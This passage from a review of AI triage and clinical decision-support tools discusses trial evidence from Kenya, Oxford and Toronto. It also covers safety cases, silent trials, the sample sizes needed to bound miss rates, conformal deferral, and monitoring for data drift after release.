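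Penda and OpenAI first studied the tool together. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to officers who had the tool with visits to officers who did not, 39,849 visits in all. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. Reviews by GPT-4.1 showed larger reductions, of 19% and 22%, which is a reason for caution about using one language model to grade another's work. The share of patients who said they were not feeling better did not differ significantly (3.8% with AI and 4.3% without).

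*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a later randomized trial by a separate team, with Penda staff among the authors. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The busiest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group.

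As in the earlier study, the written record improved. The odds that reviewers found the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI. Better notes may reflect better care, but the tool reads the notes and prompts officers to complete them, so the notes could improve more than patients' health. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis, and two authors held stock options in Penda.

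### Do staff catch wrong advice?

Makers of hospital tools often point out that a clinician makes the final decision. The protection this gives depends on whether the clinician and the tool make the same mistakes. Suppose a tool misses 20% of emergencies and a nurse working alone misses 34%, as in Sax's data. Together they miss 7% if their mistakes are unrelated and either can raise the alarm, but 20% if the nurse simply accepts the tool's rating. Their mistakes are probably related, since a patient with vague symptoms can mislead both.

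The Nairobi trial gives unusually direct evidence of how clinicians respond to advice. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision on whether to follow it was unjustified in 716 cases.

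At most 42 of those 716 decisions involved bad advice, so the usual failure was to disregard, at least in part, advice that the panel did not consider unsafe. This also limits what the trial can show about the tool, since a correct alert cannot help a patient if the officer does not act on it. In one case described by Michigan Public (2026), an alert did prompt a clinical officer to listen again to an infant's chest. She heard signs of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and said she would have missed it on any other day.

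The same data are weak evidence about the opposite danger, that staff accept bad advice, because there were only 42 cases and the alerts were mostly right. A tool that is usually right may make this danger worse because staff get little practice at disagreeing with it. One warning comes from the radiologists whose own sensitivity fell when they came to rely on a mammogram reader. Bean and colleagues cite two further studies, one of radiologists and one of physicians working on diagnostic problems, in which people with AI did worse than the AI alone. People in those studies discarded more good advice than bad.

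Members of the public are less likely to catch a mistake. Some participants in the Oxford trial corrected a chatbot after it misunderstood them, but most lacked the medical knowledge to check a plausible answer.

### Rare emergencies and changing tools

The patients who could be harmed most by under-triage are largely missing from these trials. The Nairobi team excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment, and CUF's patients were told not to use the symptom checker in an emergency. Among the patients whom Agweyu and colleagues analysed, 31 died or went into hospital, 14 with AI and 17 without. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which would be a large effect for any tool.

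Invented scenarios avoid this problem because researchers can include as many emergencies as they like. But the Oxford participants received £2.25 each and were not frightened or in pain. Real fear might make people describe their symptoms either more carefully or less carefully than these participants did.

Each trial also took place under conditions that other sites may not share. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, so its clinics may have had less room to improve than others in Kenya. CUF's patients could see a doctor quickly, unlike patients in many public systems. The American triage tool uses a separate model for each site, so a fourth hospital would install a model that Taylor and colleagues never tested.

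Publication also takes time. The Oxford results appeared 16 months after the last participant finished, and the Nairobi results 11 months after the last patient enrolled. Both trials used GPT-4o. Penda designed AI Consult to make the model easy to replace, and a newer model might give better advice. The trial would still be a reasonable guide to how often busy clinical officers act on a red alert, though that could change if the new model raised alerts more often.

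## What to show before releasing a triage tool

A randomized trial shows how a tool worked in other clinics, often with a model that its maker has since replaced, but a hospital has to decide whether to use the current version for its own patients. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that others can check them. It consists of a claim, an argument that divides the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each.

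### Building a safety case

For a triage tool, the claim might be that nurses who use it in a particular emergency department will under-triage no more than 20% of adults who need critical treatment. This claim could be split into four smaller ones: that 20% is an acceptable limit, that the training data cover the kinds of adults this department sees, that the model meets the limit on test patients, and that nurses using the installed tool meet it too. A good result on test patients supports only the third, and writing out the argument shows what evidence is missing.

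In AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, engineers build the safety case alongside the software. They work through six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage ends with a written argument, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage if something fails. For example, if verification shows that the model misses a kind of patient, they may have to collect more data or reconsider the requirement.

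In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The program guides treatment rather than triage, but the method also applies to triage tools. The team defined four hazards with clinical experts and counted them in 984,269 recorded decision points.

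| Hazard | Times the situation arose | Clinicians took the hazardous action |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, but no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

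The AI Clinician chose the hazardous action less often than clinicians did for three of the hazards, with no significant difference for the rare hazard in the third row. The team then retrained the model with a penalty for each hazardous choice. Clinicians made 21,489 hazardous choices in total, the original model made 20,079, and the retrained model made 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

The study by Festor and colleagues is a good example of turning a vague worry into something countable, but its evidence is thin. The team counted the retrained model's choices in its own training data, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform at a second hospital. Some of the clinicians' choices counted as hazardous were probably deliberate, since certain patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure. The retrained model also still made nearly 19,000 hazardous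 recommendations. Recorded measurements define all four hazards, so a fixed rule outside the model could have flagged every hazardous recommendation for a doctor to confirm. The team says its approach is necessary but not sufficient, and it left data management and field testing to other work.

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that methods like AMLAS do not fully address how clinicians interact with a tool. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, but AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and leaves the rest to a safety case for the whole system. For triage, the whole-system safety case matters at least as much, because clinical officers in Nairobi often disregarded good advice.

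### Seven requirements

The failures found in laboratories, hospitals and trials suggest seven things to show before release.

| Show before release | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| A written statement of the patients, sites, inputs and users covered | Staff use the tool on patients or equipment that nobody tested |
| A limit on under-triage, set against current practice | Good overall accuracy hides missed emergencies |
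| Tests of foreseeable shifts and of wording | The model relies on a shortcut, or its advice changes with the patient's tone |
| Results by subgroup | A good average hides a group for whom the tool works badly |
| A silent trial at each site, with a locally set threshold | A threshold from another hospital misses cases or swamps staff with alarms |
| A study with real users | Patients leave out symptoms, or staff ignore correct alerts |
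| Staged release with stopping rules | A failure reaches every patient before anyone notices |

The written statement should go beyond a phrase like "adults in the emergency department" and name the software version, the makes of monitor or scanner, the units and file formats, and how soon after arrival the tool needs each input. It should also list exclusions, such as children. If the tool was studied only with nurses, the statement should not cover use by patients at home.

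Hawkins and colleagues suggest setting an acceptable level of risk by looking to an existing system, published standards, or people who know the setting. In triage, the existing system is usually a nurse. In the Californian data, nurses rated 34% of the patients who needed a critical intervention below the two most urgent levels. Departments varied widely, so a hospital should measure its own nurses on the same patients and by the same definition as the tool. The hospital also needs a limit on over-triage, because a tool could avoid missing any emergencies by rating every patient as one.

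The choice of measure can hide under-triage. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three language models on 200 invented cases based on real visits to 19 Nigerian primary health centres. Conventional sensitivity figures hid a 77-point under-triage gap in one model. This can happen if a test counts any referral as a success, even one for next week. The best model also depended on whether the clinic's priority was catching emergencies, limiting the load on the health system or balancing the two, and a supplier cannot choose that priority for the clinic.

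### Testing shifts and wording

Developers can test many shifts on old records by changing one thing at a time. They can delete doctors' orders, leave a field blank, convert a measurement to other units or add more patients with minor complaints. Deleting the orders would have exposed much of the weakness in Epic's first sepsis model. For imaging tools, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* recommends that, before a tool's output affects care, researchers document stress tests on images with severe metal artefacts or anatomy absent from the training data.

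For chatbots, the equivalent is to reword the patient's message and have both the chatbot and doctors judge each version. *Sense and Sensitivity* did this with 2,454 versions of 671 cases, asking whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original wording, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of doctors 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual doctors. More colourful wording lowered its accuracy by 10 points. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, had the lowest accuracy on the original wording but never lost more than 3.6 points.

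Some of that fall could reflect real changes in meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority answer stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average and Qwen2.5's by 13.0, while the doctors' rose by 0.8. All five models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the test is easy to repeat on them. A developer could also vary the format, as *The MedPerturb Dataset* does by turning a written case into a conversation and then summarizing the conversation.

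Such tests cover only the changes that someone thinks of. Shakhovska and colleagues proved that two models can pass every prediction-based check and still behave differently later. They also consider closed models, where a hospital that cannot inspect a supplier's model would need the supplier to audit it or give an independent evaluator access to its internal workings. This would be useful for a widely sold tool, but no existing method for reading a large model's internals can rule out all such failures.

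### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the tool scores patients as they arrive, but staff do not see the scores. The hospital later compares the scores with what happened to the patients. The tool has not affected anyone's care, so it has not distorted the recorded outcomes, as it does once staff act on its scores.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would eventually need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-back images. In the silent trial it was 0.50, because the model flagged every kidney.

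The team first noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model's inputs raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, so the model's inputs differed slightly even after the same cropping and adjustment. Converting the new images to JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets of images, and it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

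A test on archived images would probably have missed this fault, because the archive was in the right format. After the repair, the threshold that had given 92% sensitivity and 69% specificity on the original test gave 97% and 54% in the second silent trial. A hospital should therefore use some of its silent-trial patients to choose the threshold and different ones to test it. If it uses the same patients for both, the threshold will fit chance features of that group and look better than it is.

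For triage, the hardest part is finding the emergencies the tool missed. The hospital could telephone a random sample of the patients rated as safe, or check their records at neighbouring hospitals. Few published trials are this thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported figures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the output against what clinicians found on site. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write some, says in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

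### Real users and staged release

A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the tool's output. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* reports that Danish researchers built a system that recognized cardiac arrest in emergency calls better than human operators did, but operators who received its alerts did not improve significantly. The paper suggests that false alarms may have reduced the operators' confidence in the system, or that the operators were already too good to improve much.

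A search of trial registries and publications found that only three of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the FDA had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness (HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026)), though some companies may hold unpublished results. Evidence of accuracy is often limited too. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 36 devices on the market that analyze eye images, of which seven had no published peer-reviewed study and eight had only one.

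The study with users can be part of a staged release. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review about women's health, proposes a silent phase, then a small pilot to see how staff handle alerts, then a study of patient outcomes with a comparison group. It also proposes suspending the tool if required inputs are missing or performance falls outside limits the hospital set beforehand. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* finds that published guidance rarely specifies such limits.

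Choosing one involves a trade-off. Suppose the acceptable miss rate is 20% and the hospital reviews the first 25 emergencies.

| Stop the pilot at | Chance of stopping if the true miss rate is 20% | Chance of stopping if it is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more misses | 11% | 85% |
| 10 or more misses | 2% | 58% |

The stricter rule stops an acceptable tool one time in nine, but the looser one lets a tool with twice the acceptable miss rate continue about four times in ten. Wrongly stopping a pilot causes only some delay, so the stricter rule seems better. The hospital should choose a rule before it sees any results, when nobody is yet tempted to explain the misses away.

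### Local validation, repeated

*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes that recurring local validation replace external validation, which researchers have often treated as the final test of a clinical model. Each hospital would test the model on its own patients before using it, and again at intervals. The paper argues that researchers usually choose external data sets because they are available, and that a good result supports a claim only about the hospital and period the data came from.

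Their best argument is that a model whose inputs reflect how a hospital works, such as which tests doctors order, should not be expected to perform as well at other hospitals. Patients and care differ so much between Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai that if a model predicted readmission equally well in all three, its success would need explaining.

Youssef and colleagues argue against relying on a test in a similar population, because nobody has a validated measure of similarity and two hospitals with the same mix of patients may have different equipment and routines. Kwong's file formats and the different thresholds that hospitals needed for Epic's second sepsis model support their argument.

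A hospital choosing between products needs to know how each has performed elsewhere before it pays to install one, so the claim that external validation is "insufficient and may not even be necessary" goes too far. An AUROC that has ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 at other hospitals is a good reason to look for another model. External studies can also include far more emergencies than one hospital sees. It makes sense to use them to choose a tool and to use local validation to decide whether to switch it on.

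Youssef and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning the model on data from the silent trial, and say that even a small amount can help. They cite a general deterioration model that researchers adapted to COVID-19 with data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the hospital has to test the new version on patients whose data weren't used for tuning.

### How many emergencies a test needs

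Suppose a tool correctly flags every one of *n* emergencies in a test. Its true miss rate *p* may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a tool catches all n emergencies in a test, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact form. To support a miss rate below 1%, a tool therefore has to catch about 300 emergencies without missing one. If 2% of patients are emergencies, the test needs about 15,000 patients, which would take five months in a department that sees 100 a day.

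A single miss makes the test longer.

| Misses in the test | Emergencies needed to support a miss rate below 1% | Patients needed if 2% are emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 24,000 |
| 2 | 628 | about 31,000 |

Good tools will often need the longer test. A tool with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching every one of 300 emergencies.

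For the same assurance about a subgroup that makes up 5% of emergencies, the hospital needs 6,000 emergencies in total, which means 300,000 patients and more than eight years. It will have to accept a weaker statement, such as an upper limit of about 10% on the subgroup's miss rate, based on 30 of its emergencies without a miss.

A tool can also look safer than it is when a subgroup is small. Kwong and colleagues reported 100% sensitivity for girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, and took the subgroup results as support for the model's safety. Only six scans in that test showed an obstructed kidney in a girl. By the formula above, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%. They reported the same figures for infants with both kidneys swollen, based on one obstructed kidney.

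A tool that gives risk estimates also needs to be tested on enough patients to check its calibration. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warn against the common rule of thumb of 100 or 200 events, because the right number depends on the model and the setting. For a model of deterioration in COVID-19 patients, they calculated a minimum of 949 patients, of whom 408 would deteriorate. The total rises steeply when the outcome is rarer. *P-POSSUM Falls Short* applies the same approach to deaths after cancer surgery, which occur at a rate of 2%, and arrives at 18,839 patients. That is close to the 15,000 above, although the two calculations have different purposes.

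These calculations assume that the test emergencies are independent and come from the place where the hospital will use the tool. A test on 300 emergencies in Boston gives an upper limit on the miss rate only for Boston. As in the earlier example of children missing from the training data, a tool that catches all 300 adult emergencies in a test may still miss half of the children's. Where children make up 10% of emergencies, its miss rate would be at least 5%, five times the limit that the test seemed to support. Testing another 3,000 adults would not reveal this, and neither would rewording four cases to make 300, a weakness already seen in the test of ChatGPT Health.

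### Deferral and conformal triage

A triage tool that passes difficult cases to a person can have fewer misses among the cases it judges. Conformal prediction is one way to choose which cases to pass on.

1. Take a finished model that gives each patient a probability of having an emergency, and a new group of patients whose outcomes are known. This is the calibration group.
2. Give each of them a strangeness score: one minus the probability that the model assigned to what really happened. A patient who had an emergency after the model put the chance at 20% scores 0.8.
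3. Sort the scores and choose a cutoff that at least 90% of them do not exceed. With 31 patients, the cutoff is the 29th lowest score.
4. For each new patient, work out the score for both possible answers, "emergency" and "no emergency", and keep every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.
5. If only "no emergency" remains, clear the patient. If only "emergency" remains, flag the patient. If both remain, or neither, defer to a person.

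With a cutoff of 0.7, the tool rules out any answer that scores higher. For a patient with a 20% risk of an emergency, "emergency" scores 0.8 and "no emergency" scores 0.2, so the tool clears the patient. At 50% risk, both answers score 0.5, so the tool rules out neither and defers. At 85% risk, it rules out "no emergency" and flags the patient.

If new patients come from the same population as the calibration group, a new patient's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time. But as the discussion of prevalence shift showed, the tool can meet that average while clearing many true emergencies.

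In their audit of this method, Li and colleagues measured how often this happens. They applied two models that predict death from lung cancer within two years to 123 patients from another collection, of whom 28 had died. They repeatedly split these patients at random into three groups: 31 to correct the model for the lower death rate, 31 to set the cutoff, and 61 to test the method. Keeping the groups separate matters because a method tested on the patients used to set its cutoff will look too good.

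The table shows average results over 200 splits for the model based on clinical data, with a 90% target.

| Method | Patients sent for human review | Patients who died but whom the tool had cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff, no correction | 100% | 0% |
| One cutoff, corrected for prevalence | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate cutoffs for deaths and survivors | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The correction more than halved the work for doctors, and overall coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. A hospital that looked only at those two figures would miss that the tool had cleared about five of the 14 patients in a typical test group who went on to die. Being cleared was weak evidence that a patient was safe, since 14.8% of all cleared patients died, compared with 22.8% of the whole cohort.

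Separate cutoffs avoided this mostly by sending nearly everyone to a doctor. With a 90% target, the method needs at least nine deaths in the calibration group to set a cutoff for deaths. With fewer, it keeps "death" as a possible answer for every patient and can clear nobody. A group of 31 contained seven deaths on average. In emergency triage, with a 99% target for true emergencies, the method would need at least 99 emergencies before it could clear anyone. If 2% of patients were emergencies, that would take about 5,000 patients.

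The audit is small, and Li and colleagues present it as a demonstration of a mechanism, not as clinical validation. All the splits reuse the same 123 patients, and predicting death within two years is different from detecting an emergency tonight. The correction barely changed the results for the second model, which was based on features of the scans. With or without it, the tool cleared about 41% of the patients who died. The audit still offers a sound lesson for a safety case, which is that a developer should report the share of true emergencies the tool clears without review alongside the share of patients it defers. Deferral also burdens patients, as it did in Thailand when the eye-screening tool rejected their photographs.

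### How strict to be

Demanding too much evidence can also harm patients. Suppose nurses miss 34% of emergencies and a new tool would miss 20%. In a department with 100 patients a day, 2% of them emergencies, each year of delay means about 100 more missed emergencies. A rule that no tool may miss more than 1% would permanently block this tool, even though it would miss fewer emergencies than the nurses do.

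This is a strong argument against an absolute limit and for setting the limit against current practice, which also makes the test much shorter. Showing that a tool with a true miss rate of 20% does better than 34%, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 65 emergencies. If 2% of patients are emergencies, that is some 3,300 patients, or about a month in the same department. The argument is a much weaker reason to skip the test, because nobody knows before the test whether the tool is better. Epic's first sepsis model also had good reported results, but it performed worse in practice.

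How much evidence a tool needs should also depend on what it does without supervision. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) calls the claim that a language model can triage patients unsupervised one of the strongest in medicine, and asks for evidence of "safe behavior under realistic uncertainty" instead of good scores on tidy cases. A tool that can only move a patient up the queue needs less evidence, since a nurse has already seen everyone in it. Where there is no nurse or doctor, as in some of the places Gabriel and Olawuyi have in mind, the fair comparison may be with no triage at all. That lowers the standard a tool has to meet, but clinics there still need to find out whether it meets that standard.

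Small hospitals have a more practical objection, which is that the method takes a lot of documentation and they have few patients to test on. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied AMLAS to a car's emergency brake, counts 34 separate pieces of documentation in a full safety case. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial in the heart services of a London children's hospital that covered 1,052 admissions. If 2% of such a group were emergencies, a tool could catch all 21 of them and its true miss rate could still be 13%.

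It is best to divide the work between the supplier and the hospital. The supplier can write most of the safety case once and gather rare emergencies from many hospitals. The small hospital can then check whether its data reach the tool in the right form, how many alerts the threshold produces, and whether staff act on them, since only it can check these things. A few weeks of patients would have revealed that Kwong's model was flagging every kidney. Similar hospitals could also pool their silent trials. None of this would detect a modest rise in missed emergencies at one small hospital, which therefore has good reason to keep the tool advisory for longer.

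A safety case needs a stated use, but people can ask a general chatbot anything. One solution is to build a narrower product. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa et al., 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads a nurse's intake note, selects one of the guidelines that telephone nurses already use, and answers its questions in order. The guideline then determines the urgency. On part of the test set, language models that triaged directly over-triaged up to 50% of cases, while the new system over-triaged at most 2% and kept under-triage low. The researchers work for the company that developed the system. The notes were in a nurse's words, so the results do not show how the system would handle a frightened patient's own message.

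A narrower product does not help people who keep asking a general chatbot about chest pain, but a company can still make a limited claim about those conversations. For example, it could claim that when an adult describes symptoms that doctors agree are an emergency, the chatbot advises emergency care and keeps to that advice even if the user plays the symptoms down. The company can use its own records to estimate how people word such messages, test each new model on a fresh sample of them, and publish the miss rate with its upper limit. It cannot foresee every use, but it should expect this one, since a quarter of American adults ask chatbots about their symptoms.

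## What to monitor after release

A tool that passed every test before release can fail six months later because a laboratory has changed a blood test or a supplier has updated its software. The hospital has to detect such failures from its routine records, some of which arrive within minutes and others after months.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as blank fields, units and patients' ages | At once | A change in what the same inputs mean |
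| Outputs, such as the share of patients flagged | Within a day | Errors that leave the total unchanged |
| Staff responses, such as overrides | Within days | Mistakes that staff and the tool share |
| Incident reports | Days to months | Harm that nobody connects with the tool |
| Outcomes, such as admissions and deaths | Weeks to months, or never | Patients who went elsewhere |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, adds IT tickets, processing times and recent changes in software or protocols to the signals to monitor. It calls for senior clinicians and safety teams to review the signals on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and after an incident, a sudden change in performance or a system update.

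The quick signals, such as recall and override rates, are indirect but can still be decisive. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-screening system that recalled three times as many women after a software update to the mammography equipment, although nobody had changed the AI. A daily count of recalls could have revealed the problem within days, long before anyone knew which women had cancer. Override rates are harder to interpret. Clinical officers in Nairobi often disregarded good advice, so a rise in overrides may mean the tool has got worse or only that the staff are busier.

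A change in the inputs may do no harm. If a new university brings many healthy young adults to a department, the average patient age falls, but the tool may still assess patients as accurately as before. Concept shift is more dangerous because it can leave the inputs unchanged. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a COVID-19 mortality model trained before there was a vaccine, which would overestimate the risk of death after vaccination became common. If the model's inputs don't include vaccination, a check on them may find nothing wrong.

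### Comparing new patients with old ones

The simplest check takes one input at a time and compares its recent values with earlier ones, such as this month's pulse rates with last year's. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. But a hospital model may have 91 inputs, and at a 5% significance level four or five of them will trigger an alarm each month by chance. Separate tests also can't detect changes in the relationships between inputs.

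Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the inputs together. It uses a kernel, a function *k* that scores how similar two patients are, for example from 0 (nothing alike) to 1 (identical). The analyst averages this score over pairs of old patients, pairs of new patients, and mixed pairs:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. If the averages are 0.40, 0.42 and 0.35, MMD² is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.12. To find out whether chance could produce 0.12, the analyst pools all the patients, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD². After 1,000 shuffles, if the real value is larger than 950 of the shuffled ones, it counts as a shift at the 5% level.

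With enough patients, the test will detect differences too small to matter. Dolin and colleagues would therefore follow it with a second test that checks whether performance has fallen by more than a preset tolerance. They would then look for the patients most affected. The second test requires correct answers, which are slow to arrive.

### The Toronto hospitals

Subasri and colleagues tried to detect harmful shifts without waiting for those answers. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Their neural network took 91 items, including laboratory results, transfusions and imaging reports, and predicted each day whether the patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They applied MMD to the network's outputs instead of the raw inputs, because this combination had worked best on artificial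 shifts such as added noise.

| Change | Did the detector find a shift? | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Men to women, or the reverse | No | Performance was similar |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No | It transferred well |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over, with mixed results for younger ones |
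| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No | No loss reported |
| Change in the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) at one hospital | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system |
| Change in the number of D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at the same hospital | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.16 for digestive diseases and 0.11 for tumours |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Only in April 2020, using two-week windows | A model that was never updated did worse than an updated one |

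Surprisingly, the detector found no shift from the more sensitive troponin test, even though a more sensitive test is a well-known cause of shift. Changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests the hospital ran did matter, and both also coincided with a 0.12 drop in performance for respiratory diseases. The team examined many diagnostic groups, so chance probably exaggerates the largest losses.

Retraining on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by about 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals, while retraining on community hospital data alone raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals. But adding more community data during fine-tuning made the model steadily worse at academic hospitals.

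The team then simulated 18 months of use, starting in March 2019. Updating the model when the detector found a shift worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule, and better than leaving it unchanged during the pandemic. The model did best when updates were 120 days apart and each used the previous 60 days of data. Longer training made the model lose what it had learned earlier.

The paper reports a gain of 0.44 in AUROC over the unchanged model, which can hardly be right. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, but the paper reports 0.75 to 0.87 for its main diagnostic groups. The direction of the result is more credible than its size. The team also seems to have chosen its settings on the same 18 months in which it measured the gain. Since nobody treated patients based on these predictions, the simulation could not show what happens when a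 model retrains on outcomes it has influenced.

### Disagreement as a warning

MMD detects changes in the patients, whether or not the model is failing. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method meant to detect the failure itself.

1. Train the model so that its last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each patient. Random draws from that range produce many alternative sets of predictions.
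2. Take a batch of familiar patients who were not used in training. Count how often each alternative set disagrees with the model's main predictions, and record the highest rate. Repeat this for many batches to establish the normal range.
3. In use, calculate the same highest rate for each batch of new patients, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of the rates for familiar batches.

One disagreement-based monitoring method relies on the training data leaving little room for models to disagree about familiar patients but plenty about unfamiliar ones. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, the method raised an alarm for 89% of batches of ten images from the new hospital and 99% of batches of 50. It was erratic on a small heart disease data set, where it detected the failure 69% of the time with 50 patients, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. Detectron,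 an older disagreement method, detected it 82% of the time, but it needs the original training data, which privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping.

The most relevant test used data from hospital inpatients. A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than competing methods. A model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 clearly lost accuracy when tested on increasingly older groups, and every method detected the change.

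D3M uses only the inputs, so it cannot detect pure concept shift, such as a new definition of sepsis. Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees under assumptions about how the shift relates to the correct answers, and a hospital needs some correct answers of its own to check those assumptions.

### How long a doubled miss rate takes to detect

Suppose a tool missed 2% of emergencies in its silent trial and now misses 4%. Call the old rate p₀ and the new one p₁. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the change, the number of emergencies needed is roughly:

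n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]² ≈ 390

A department with 20 emergencies a week needs about 20 weeks to collect 390, plus another month for the last results if it counts admissions and deaths within 30 days. Of those 390 patients, the tool will have missed about 16, eight more than at the old rate. Larger failures can be detected much sooner. By the same formula, a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 40% takes only 29 emergencies to detect, or about ten days.

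No hospital should wait 20 weeks before looking at its data. But if an analyst repeats an ordinary 5% significance test every week on all the data so far, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 weeks is about 25%.

A sequential test lets an analyst check the results repeatedly as they come in. The analyst starts with a score of 1 and doubles it for each missed emergency, because misses are twice as likely at a 4% miss rate as at 2%. For each emergency caught, the analyst multiplies the score by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the true miss rate is still 2%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the analyst checks. If the rate was 4% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 400 emergencies on average.

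This test suits a new tool better than an old one. A long run of good results pushes the score close to zero, so if the tool deteriorates in its third year, the score will take longer to rise enough to show it. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) control chart avoids this. It uses the logarithms of the same numbers, adding 0.69 for a miss and subtracting 0.02 for a catch, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. With an alarm limit of 3, the chart would give a false alarm about once every three years in this department and detect a doubled miss rate after about 14 weeks on average. A lower limit would shorten the detection time but cause more false alarms.

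### Auditing the patients rated non-urgent

These calculations assume that the hospital learns about every miss, but the misses are hidden among the patients rated non-urgent. If 2% of patients are emergencies, the department above sees about 1,000 patients a week. A tool that wrongly flags 10% of the non-emergencies would rate about 880 of them as non-urgent. Even at the doubled miss rate, fewer than one of those 880 is an emergency on average. Doctors who reviewed a random 100 of the 880 each week would find a miss about every 11 weeks.

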